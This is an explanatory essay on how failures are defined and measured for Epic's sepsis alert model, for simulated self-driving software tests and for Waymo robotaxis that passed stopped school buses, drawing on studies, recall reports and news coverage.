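Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model in 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their co-authors at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation. They compared the model's scores with patients' later condition in 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. Michigan's threshold was a score of 6, within Epic's suggested range.

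Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients that a test flags, here 22 of 66, or 33%. *Specificity* is the share of the other patients that it correctly does not flag, here 775 of 934, or 83%. Bedside staff care more about the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are right. That was 22 of 181, or 12%, so they had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The *negative predictive value*, the share of patients without an alert who had no sepsis, was 95%. This offers little reassurance, because 93% of all the patients had no sepsis.

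A hospital can catch more cases by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that Michigan measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

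### Epic's reply

The model had therefore failed by its developer's own advertised figure. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would be better for attending doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed even more cases than the two thirds already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the gap in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Local tuning might have narrowed that gap.

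Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of two federal health agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. Part of the shortfall therefore came from the choice of test oracle, which a hospital could not have known from the figure of 0.76 to 0.83 alone.

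### What the doctors already knew

A correct sepsis alarm is useless if the doctor has already prescribed antibiotics. In every 1,000 hospital stays, the model flagged 22 patients with sepsis, but only about five of them had not received timely antibiotics. In the full data, that was 183 patients, or 7% of everyone with sepsis. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* says the tool identified 7% of the sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, which is easy to misread as a share of only the patients whose treatment came late.

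Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) investigated the timing directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They calculated the model's results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. In the strictest version, they kept only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. That sign was an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which often builds up in the blood during sepsis.

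| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's measured performance fell from apparently strong to no better than guessing, although its scores were the same throughout. Kamran and colleagues attribute this to *label leakage*, which means that the inputs already contain traces of the answer. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

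Some of the drop occurs because the record holds little information early in a stay, which would make prediction hard for any model. The researchers built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests leakage as well as limited data. Using only scores from before a lactate order is also a severe test, since the order shows only that a doctor is considering sepsis, and an alert might still speed up treatment. But when the researchers kept every score up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was still only 0.55.

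### Whether patients did better

In response to the 2024 study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that hospitals using the same model had published results showing antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis.

The second figure fits a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, which *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises. It appears to be the study at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, that an Epic nursing director discussed in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*. For 285 patients, the record displayed a sepsis warning and the software also notified a pharmacist. The other 313 received standard care. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the warning group and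 3.0 hours in the standard care group. Patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those who received standard care.

This is better evidence of benefit than any AUC, and it suggests that a model which ranks patients poorly can still speed up treatment. But the trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist, so a hospital that installs only the score should not expect the same result. Other alarms have had mixed results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found that they were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, however, describes a randomised test in which a machine-learning alert for septic shock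 hardly changed the rate of early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%).

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single weighted sum with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones, and let hospitals retrain the model on their own patients. Epic also replaced its old definition of sepsis with the international definition, Sepsis-3. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition".

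The new version is clearly better than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Counting only scores from before the first sign of clinical suspicion lowered the new version's AUC slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Most alerts were still false alarms. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations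 still ran the old one.

The new model's measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and compared one set of scores with three official definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. The choice of patients affected the AUC even more. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. About two thirds of all the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and such patients are mostly easy to tell from those with sepsis.

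Researchers must also decide whether to count patients or alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the new model on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. The usual method gives each patient one score, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. By this method, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, useful alerts.

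All the Sepsis-3 results count a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they leave out cases that both the doctors and the model missed. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the definition, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, since recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new model arrived and the sites had used the old alerts before. The definition may also date sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model can therefore predict that onset hours ahead and still alert after clinicians would have started treatment.

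### When the patients change

A validation tests a model on one group of patients at one time. *Dataset shift* occurs when the patients, or the way staff treat them and keep records, come to differ from those in the model's training data. The model stays the same, unlike in a regression that follows a software update. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives an example. A model learns that patients whose doctors order lactate tests often have sepsis. A new hospital policy then has doctors order the test more widely, so an order becomes only weak evidence of sepsis.

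A model's performance can decline gradually. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

A hospital can't directly measure a loss of accuracy until it knows which patients had sepsis. Clinicians may need days of test results to decide that, and someone then has to extract the answer from the records. The model's inputs and scores are available immediately, so the hospital can compare this week's with those from a reference period. For a measurement such as heart rate, it can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of patients below each value in the two periods, takes the largest difference, and calculates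 how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. For alerts, the hospital can compare the proportion of patients flagged in each period.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the original model around the arrival of the first COVID-19 cases. On an average day in the three weeks before the first cases, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients (9%). In the three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634 (21%). The difference is about 20 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between samples this large. That figure is too high because the same patients appear on successive days, but no reasonable correction would make the change look like chance. At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

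The test shows that something changed, but it does not show that the model got worse. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have needed an alert. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. In the Michigan table above, if the number of patients with sepsis doubled from 66 to 132 while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, alerts would rise from 181 to 192, and the share of alerts that were correct would rise from 12% to 23%.

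Accuracy can also fall without triggering any such test. If Mass General Brigham had switched from the Medicare definition of sepsis to the CDC's, the model's AUC would have dropped from 0.94 to 0.85 with every input and score unchanged. The same can happen if the disease changes, so that patients with the same readings become more or less likely to have sepsis. Testing many inputs will also produce false alarms. The revised model has 66 inputs, and testing each one weekly at the usual 5% significance level would flag about three a week even if nothing had changed.

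A flagged input is most worrying when the model relies on it heavily and the change comes from policy or record-keeping, as with the lactate tests, because the entry no longer means what it meant in training. When the patients have changed, the flag is a reason to have clinicians review a sample of recent cases and to recalculate accuracy once the outcomes are in. Dutta and colleagues recalculated accuracy every week for five and a half months and found no drift. They had more than 200 Sepsis-3 cases a week, but the group's two smallest hospitals together had only about four, too few for a reliable weekly figure.

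## Simulated cars that leave their lane

Researchers who test self-driving software in simulation disagree about which drives to count as failures, even though they have almost complete evidence of what happened. A simulated drive takes about a minute to run and check, and the simulator records every vehicle's position and speed. Crashes are the easiest to classify, although people still argue about blame. It is harder to decide whether a drive failed when a wheel crosses the line, the car stops suddenly, or it waits at an empty junction.

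### The out-of-bounds rule

Much of this research tests lane keeping. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A test begins as a list of points on a map. The simulator joins the points into a smooth curve and draws a road around it. The software under test then drives a car along the road while the simulator records the car's position, speed and steering. The car fails the test if it leaves its lane, which is called going *out of bounds*.

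Researchers also hold competitions for tools that design such roads. Each road must be continuous, fit on the map and never cross itself. The aim is to make the car drift out of its lane, and a test counts as "effective" if it does. The public collection SensoDat contains more than 32,000 of these tests.

The out-of-bounds rule is popular because it is easy to apply, requiring only the car's path and the edges of the lane, with no labels or human judges. But a tester still has to decide how much of the car may cross the line. Suppose a car 2 metres wide drives in a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 75 centimetres on each side when the car is centred. If the car drifts 1.2 metres to the right of centre in a bend, 45 centimetres of it are over the line, a little under a quarter of its width. A tester who allows no part of the car over the line records a failure, while one who allows up to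 half its width records a pass. Two studies can therefore report very different numbers of failures for the same software on the same roads.

Testers also have to choose how long a car may stay on the line. *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* (Evans, Soffa and Elbaum, 2020) describes a small programming language for writing driving rules. One sample rule deducts a point each time the car drives on a line for more than three seconds. The testing tool scenoRITA allows five seconds on the line between two lanes, so a car that spends four seconds there would pass its check but lose a point under the three-second rule.

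Evans and her co-authors also checked whether such choices affect which software ranks best. They scored 474 programs that students had written for a Udacity driving course, running each one thirty times. The scoring rules came from the course, a 2019 competition and Apollo, an open-source driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu. Two of the three rule sets ranked the programs in much the same order, but each agreed only moderately with the third, so a student's rank depended partly on which rules were used.

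### What people thought of the same drives

One way to judge a rule is to compare it with people's sense of danger. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) did this in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, with 50 participants and two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA. Participants watched drives on an ordinary screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, both from outside the car and from the driver's seat. In each setting, after a practice drive, they rated one drive on a clear road and one with obstacles from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In CARLA they also took some drives where they controlled the speed from a keyboard while the software steered.

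People rated drives that stayed in lane as safer than drives that left it, so the out-of-bounds rule reflects something they care about. Birchler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's ratings of driving quality correlated with measures of the car's sideways position.

However, the rule treats drifting onto empty grass the same as drifting into an obstacle, while the participants rated out-of-bounds drives as much less safe when there were obstacles. Obstacles made no significant difference to their ratings of drives that stayed in lane. One participant thought a car "was driving well" even though it left the road at the end, because "there was no object it bumped into".

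Under this rule, a car can also pass while driving dangerously, as long as it stays in its lane. Birchler and colleagues give the example of a car in CARLA that drives through a red light. In another example, from BeamNG.tech, a car travelling at 50 km/h does not slow down for a speed bump and heads for a row of solid posts.

The headset made no significant difference to the ratings, but control over the speed did. People felt safer with that control, although the software could still steer them into a crash. Some of that confidence was reasonable, since a person can slow down before a hazard. But it complicates using human ratings as the test oracle, because the ratings depend on the viewer's role as well as on the software's driving. The participants also came mainly from academic computer science and saw only a few roads, so testers can't use the study to decide where to set the tolerance.

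### Adding traffic law and comfort

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) uses a wider definition of failure. It presents DriveFuzz, a tool that alters simulated drives until the car fails. A car fails if it hits something, breaks a traffic rule (by speeding, leaving its lane or running a red light) or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a good reason. Checking for cars that stood still revealed several faults. One system treated stop signs as red lights and kept waiting for them to turn green. Another mistook the level road at the foot of a steep hill for an obstacle and stopped permanently.

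If a drive breaks none of these rules, DriveFuzz calculates a quality score:

score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d)

Here *d* is the closest the car came to another road user, and *c* is a weight the tester chooses. Oversteer means that the car turns more than the steering should produce, and understeer means that it turns less, usually because the tyres are slipping. The tool counts each simulated frame in which one of these events occurs. Braking is "hard" at 0.6 times the acceleration due to gravity, or about 5.9 m/s².

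Suppose *c* is 1. A drive with four frames of hard braking and a closest distance of half a metre scores −(4 + 2) = −6. A drive with no hard braking and a closest distance of 10 metres scores −0.1. DriveFuzz keeps the lower-scoring drive, changes it a little more, perhaps by adding a pedestrian or an icy patch, and runs it again. Hard braking and near misses therefore guide the search but never count as failures.

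The tool found 30 new bugs in two driving systems, Autoware and CARLA's Behavior Agent, and three in the CARLA simulator itself. In one of the simulator bugs, the car ran into a building during a left turn because CARLA did not properly apply Autoware's commands to steer harder and harder to the left. The tool correctly recorded a collision, but a tester who relied only on that record would have blamed Autoware.

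*SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also counted discomfort as a failure. It tested Apollo on maps of three places in California, using five rules based on a grading scheme by Apollo's developers. The table gives the average number of distinct violations found with each rule.

| Rule | The car fails if it | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | touches another road user or obstacle | 386 |
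| Speeding | exceeds the limit by more than 8 km/h | 21 |
| Lane change | spends more than 5 seconds on the line | 291 |
| Acceleration | speeds up by more than 4 m/s² | 132 |
| Braking | slows down by more than 4 m/s² | 196 |

Nearly a third of the 1,026 violations (328) concerned only comfort. A tester who looked only for collisions would have reported 386 problems in the same drives.

In one of these drives, Apollo did not predict that a truck would cross the junction ahead. It braked at 4.3 m/s² and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the truck hit it a second later. scenoRITA's rules count two failures in this drive, a collision and hard braking. DriveFuzz would have recorded the collision but not the braking, which was below its limit of 5.9 m/s². If the truck had stopped in time, scenoRITA would still have reported a failure, and DriveFuzz might have reported none.

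### Whose fault a crash is

A tool that searches for crashes will nearly always find some if the other simulated drivers behave badly enough. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite a manual review of 192 crashes produced by the tool AV-Fuzzer. The reviewers blamed the other vehicles for 151. Li and colleagues argue that such crashes should not count against the software, because an automated car has not failed if another driver runs a stop sign and causes an accident.

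Almanee and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that driving software should be able to cope with aggressive drivers and jaywalkers because they are common. Kim and colleagues likewise list it as a bug that neither of their systems takes evasive action when a reckless vehicle approaches from behind or from the side.

Legal blame seems the wrong test here, because a good human driver often avoids crashes that would have been someone else's fault, and passengers would want the same from software. But a crash that no braking or steering could have prevented shows nothing about the software. A fair count of failures therefore needs evidence that a safe response existed.

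Tests can also be too easy. In an example from Li and colleagues, two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment. If one starts more than 10 metres further away than the other, they will miss each other even if the automated car never reacts. The millions of accident-free miles a company reports may include many such encounters.

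### Irrational failures and overcaution

Li and colleagues designed their own tests to avoid both problems. The car under test has to give way to another vehicle, which approaches at the speed limit. Beyond the point where their paths meet, a third vehicle stands still in the road. The car can wait, or it can go first and then stop behind the stationary vehicle. Going first is safe if two conditions hold:

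- T ≤ a/v, where T is the time the car needs to reach the meeting point, a is the other vehicle's distance from that point and v is its speed.
- s ≤ f, where s is the distance the car then needs to stop and f is the distance from the meeting point to the stationary vehicle.

Suppose the car needs 3 seconds to reach the meeting point and then 10 metres to stop, and the other vehicle travels at 15 metres per second. The smallest safe gap is 3 × 15 = 45 metres, with the stationary vehicle at least 10 metres beyond the meeting point. This is the hardest version of the test in which the car can safely go first. With a gap of 40 metres, the car should wait.

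Li and colleagues use this boundary to separate several kinds of failure. If the car goes at 40 metres and crashes, they call this a *transition failure* because the case was borderline. If it goes safely at 45 metres but crashes at 60, where it has more room, they call the failure *irrational*. If it does not go at 60 metres, there is no crash, but they still count this as a failure, *irrational overcaution*, because waiting needlessly holds up traffic.

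They tested eight open autopilots. Four (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) consist of separate modules for tasks such as detecting objects and planning a path. The other four are end-to-end AI systems, which learn to turn sensor data into driving. The table gives the percentage of tests that each one failed when merging at a yield sign.

| Autopilot | Transition failure | Irrational safety failure | Irrational overcaution |
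|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8 | – | 12.7 |
| Autoware | 18.0 | – | – |
| Carla | 9.0 | – | – |
| LGSVL | 31.5 | – | – |
| InterFuser | 5.1 | 1.7 | – |
| MILE | 9.5 | – | – |
| Transfuser | 6.8 | 4.2 | – |
| LMDrive | 2.5 | 4.9 | – |

Apollo has the lowest failure rate of the eight systems, 0.8%, when only unsafe merges count as failures. Counting overcaution as well raises its rate to 13.5% and drops it to sixth place. Neither ranking is quite fair, because the first ignores overcaution and the second counts a needless wait the same as a crash, which is much more serious. The tests also concentrate on difficult moments, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving. Measuring overcaution is still useful because software can avoid most collisions by hardly moving. Checking only for collisions would have passed Autoware, MILE and Transfuser in the lane-change tests, even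 though they never changed lane from any of the starting positions, however much room they had.

The irrational safety failures were less common but more troubling. Five of the eight autopilots had them, including all four end-to-end systems, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the types of test where they occurred. These five autopilots sometimes failed easier tests even though they passed harder ones of the same kind, so testers can't assume, as they often do, that a car which passes the hardest test will pass the easier ones.

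Small changes to the scene could also produce needless caution. LMDrive merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point, but when the researchers added a second car ten metres behind the first, it waited for both to pass. The second car should not have changed the decision, so a tester can use the two scenes as a metamorphic relation.

### Wrong steering angles and wrong drives

All these tests evaluate a whole drive. DeepTest instead compared steering angles on single recorded images, which is much faster. The two approaches can give different results because, in a simulator or on a road, each steering output moves the car and so changes the next image, but it has no effect on recorded images.

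A large steering error may do no harm if it is brief. Suppose a network receives 30 pictures a second and, for one of them, steers 20 degrees too far to the left. The wheels have hardly begun to turn when the next picture arrives and the network corrects the error. This would count as a serious failure in a test on recorded pictures, but the car might barely leave its path.

A tiny steering error can take a car out of its lane if it persists. Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles is travelling at 20 metres per second on a straight road. If its front wheels point a tenth of a degree too far to the right, it will be about 1.2 metres off course after three seconds. In a typical lane, part of the car would be over the line by then. Yet an error of a tenth of a degree would fall within any reasonable tolerance for a single picture. Whether the car leaves its lane depends on whether the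 network corrects the drift. A test on recorded pictures can't measure this because the network's steering doesn't move the car.

The same gap exists between other parts of a driving system. Kim and colleagues describe an Autoware fault in which the perception software measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car. This had no visible effect on its own, but the planning software also did not account for the car's size, so the edge of the bumper hit the obstacle as the car turned past. The crash occurred only when the obstacle stood within a 66-centimetre range. A test of the perception software alone might well have missed the fault.

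Another fault, in a steering setting, led to a perception failure. Autoware steers towards a point some distance ahead, and its default setting put that point too far away. In sharp right turns at low speed, the car cut the corner and drove over the kerb. This put it on an unexpected path, where the perception software failed to identify the fences and street lights. In other crashes, Autoware correctly detected vehicles approaching from the side and from behind, but its planner took into account only what was in front.

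Even a test of the full system may leave out some of its software. The simulation that Almanee and colleagues used for Apollo moves the car exactly as the planner specifies, without simulating the software that controls the steering and brakes. It could not have revealed a fault like Autoware's corner-cutting, which arose in that control software.

The same situation can also end differently depending on how the car got into it, so passing a whole drive doesn't guarantee that the car would pass a test started partway through. When Li and colleagues started a test with Apollo braking from 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had after slowing to that speed from 30. In another experiment, the Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely, but when they restarted the test partway through that run, with the vehicles in the same positions and at the same speeds, it accelerated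 more gently and crashed. Of the eight autopilots, only LGSVL braked the same way from a given state regardless of how it had got there, and none accelerated the same way.

### Predicting failures before they happen

Some researchers try to predict failures while the car is still driving normally. SelfOracle, one of the tools that checked altered digits in the image-classifier studies, was designed for this. It learns to reconstruct front-camera images from ordinary driving, and it predicts a higher risk of failure when it reconstructs a new image badly. It needs no access to the driving software's internals.

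But an unfamiliar scene is not always dangerous. SelfOracle may also rebuild a dangerous scene very well if it looks ordinary, such as a car crossing the road ahead on a sunny day. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) therefore tried to predict collisions from movement. Their tool, Foresee, starts with a recorded simulation in which nothing went wrong and looks for near misses.

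Foresee first selects the vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and the pedestrians that came within 50 metres, and checks whether their paths crossed the car's path. If they did not, it calculates whether slight changes to the car's speed and turning would have brought it within 2 metres of the other road user. It then ranks the risky moments and re-simulates a few seconds around each of the worst ones with small changes, such as replacing the other vehicle with a different model or giving it a random steering angle. Foresee helps testers decide what to test next and is not an alarm for a car on the road. It relies on the exact positions that a simulator provides, which a real car would have to estimate.

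Naziri and Stocco tested Foresee on InterFuser and Transfuser, using drives that had ended without a collision. For comparison, they used SelfOracle to choose the risky moments, and chose others at random. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per drive, Foresee led to about 122 collisions, SelfOracle to 88 and random choice to 53. Most of the advantage came from InterFuser, where the figures were 94, 65 and 33. For Transfuser they were 28, 23 and 21, so Foresee was only slightly better than random choice on that system.

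The researchers also ran an exhaustive search on InterFuser, which tested a clip around almost every second of each drive. It found 233 collisions, two and a half times as many as Foresee did, though many of its clips overlapped and could expose the same danger more than once. The search took about 43 days of computing, too long for most developers to repeat after every change to the software.

These results depend on what counts as a failure. Foresee's changes are small and obey the simulator's physical limits, but a realistic swerve by another vehicle can still be impossible to avoid, so a collision after one does not by itself show that the driving software made a mistake. The restarts also make collisions harder to interpret, because InterFuser and Transfuser both accelerated inconsistently in the tests by Li and colleagues. Either might crash in a ten-second clip yet handle the same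 moment safely in a longer drive. Before treating one of these collisions as a bug, developers would need to check that the car could have avoided it and that it also happens when the drive runs from the beginning.

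## Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and the law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped until the signals end. This rule leaves less room for argument than a limit on how long a simulated car's wheel may stay on a line. From September 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The taxis hit nobody, but they broke a legal requirement, and people disagreed about how much that mattered.

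### The change that sent cars past the bus

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed in December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The report covers 3,067 vehicles, all belonging to Waymo.

The cars' software already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September it was in wide use. A car with this version would correctly slow or stop for a school bus, but while it waited, the software could wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then prioritised clearing the way over staying still, and the car drove on with the bus's stop arm still out. According to Waymo, the feature had never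 caused this behaviour before the release, so the problem was a regression.

Waymo's first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November. When its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, none of the cars still ran the recalled software.

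### A hazard without a malfunction

Nothing in these cars had broken. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard covers hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a subject engineers call the *safety of the intended functionality*.

Developers following ISO 21448 look for two kinds of weakness. An *insufficiency of specification* is a wrong or incomplete description of what the car should do in some situation. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what a component can do, such as a camera's inability to pick out a dark figure at night. A *triggering condition* is anything in the scene that causes either weakness to produce dangerous behaviour.

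The standard also sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers should make known hazardous situations safer by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They should search for unknown ones through testing and by monitoring cars on the road. They can stop when they can justify the remaining risk as acceptable, even if it isn't zero.

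The school-bus behaviour fits this scheme well. The wrong prediction was a performance insufficiency. The rule that let the car move off while red lights were flashing was an insufficiency of specification, and a stopped bus was the triggering condition. The correction Waymo describes changes the rule, so that the software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying still for a bus with active signals. This is sensible because the software will sometimes predict wrongly again, and the car should then stay where it is.

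### Who saw the violations

Traffic law served as the test oracle, but detecting violations still required someone to observe the cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that Austin's school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Police check the video and send the vehicle's owner a $300 citation. Atlanta's reports depended on people who happened to see a violation, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* by Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. The Austin district documented 19 violations by late November 2025 and Atlanta's schools recorded six, but Austin's cameras may explain the difference as much as the cars' driving does.

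Waymo has its own way of detecting violations, which it calls field monitoring. Field monitoring caught the 22 September event even though no citation followed, and it can find violations in cities without bus cameras. But outsiders learn of these violations only if Waymo reports them or a regulator demands the records.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A car with no safety operator approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened its investigation on 17 October and noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, which made earlier incidents of the same kind likely. Koopman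 argues that Waymo acted only once public pressure began. It is unclear from the company's recall report who noticed the problem first, because the report gives only "October" as the date its engineers discovered it.

NHTSA also defined failure more broadly than passing a bus with its stop arm out. In a 2025 letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, the agency asked about any car that passed a bus while the stop arm was out or while the bus was preparing to load or unload children, doing so, or finishing. A car that passed just as the arm began to move would count, even without a citation.

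These differences make the totals hard to compare. Waymo counted 12 citations that it had traced to one software problem. The school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. The recall report doesn't account for the other eight. Waymo may not have known about some of them, or may have traced them to a different cause.

### Violations after the correction

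Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had occurred since then, and demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because the update didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. On 24 November Tanya Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall in early December but kept its cars on the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

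That month the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total had reached 24. A car park is a limited test of this behaviour because it lacks ordinary traffic, and several cars were passing during the best-documented violation.

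That violation took place in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account based on video. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order a recall. A bus had stopped on a five-lane street with no central divider, its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

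The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car.

### The car, the person or the arrangement

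The car correctly stopped, but a remote assistant then gave the wrong answer when its software requested confirmation of whether the bus's signals were active. The question had a clear right answer, so human error seems to be part of the cause. The request also suggests a weakness in perception, because it was daylight, the weather was clear and school buses are designed to be as visible as possible. However, a cautious system might request confirmation even when its confidence was high.

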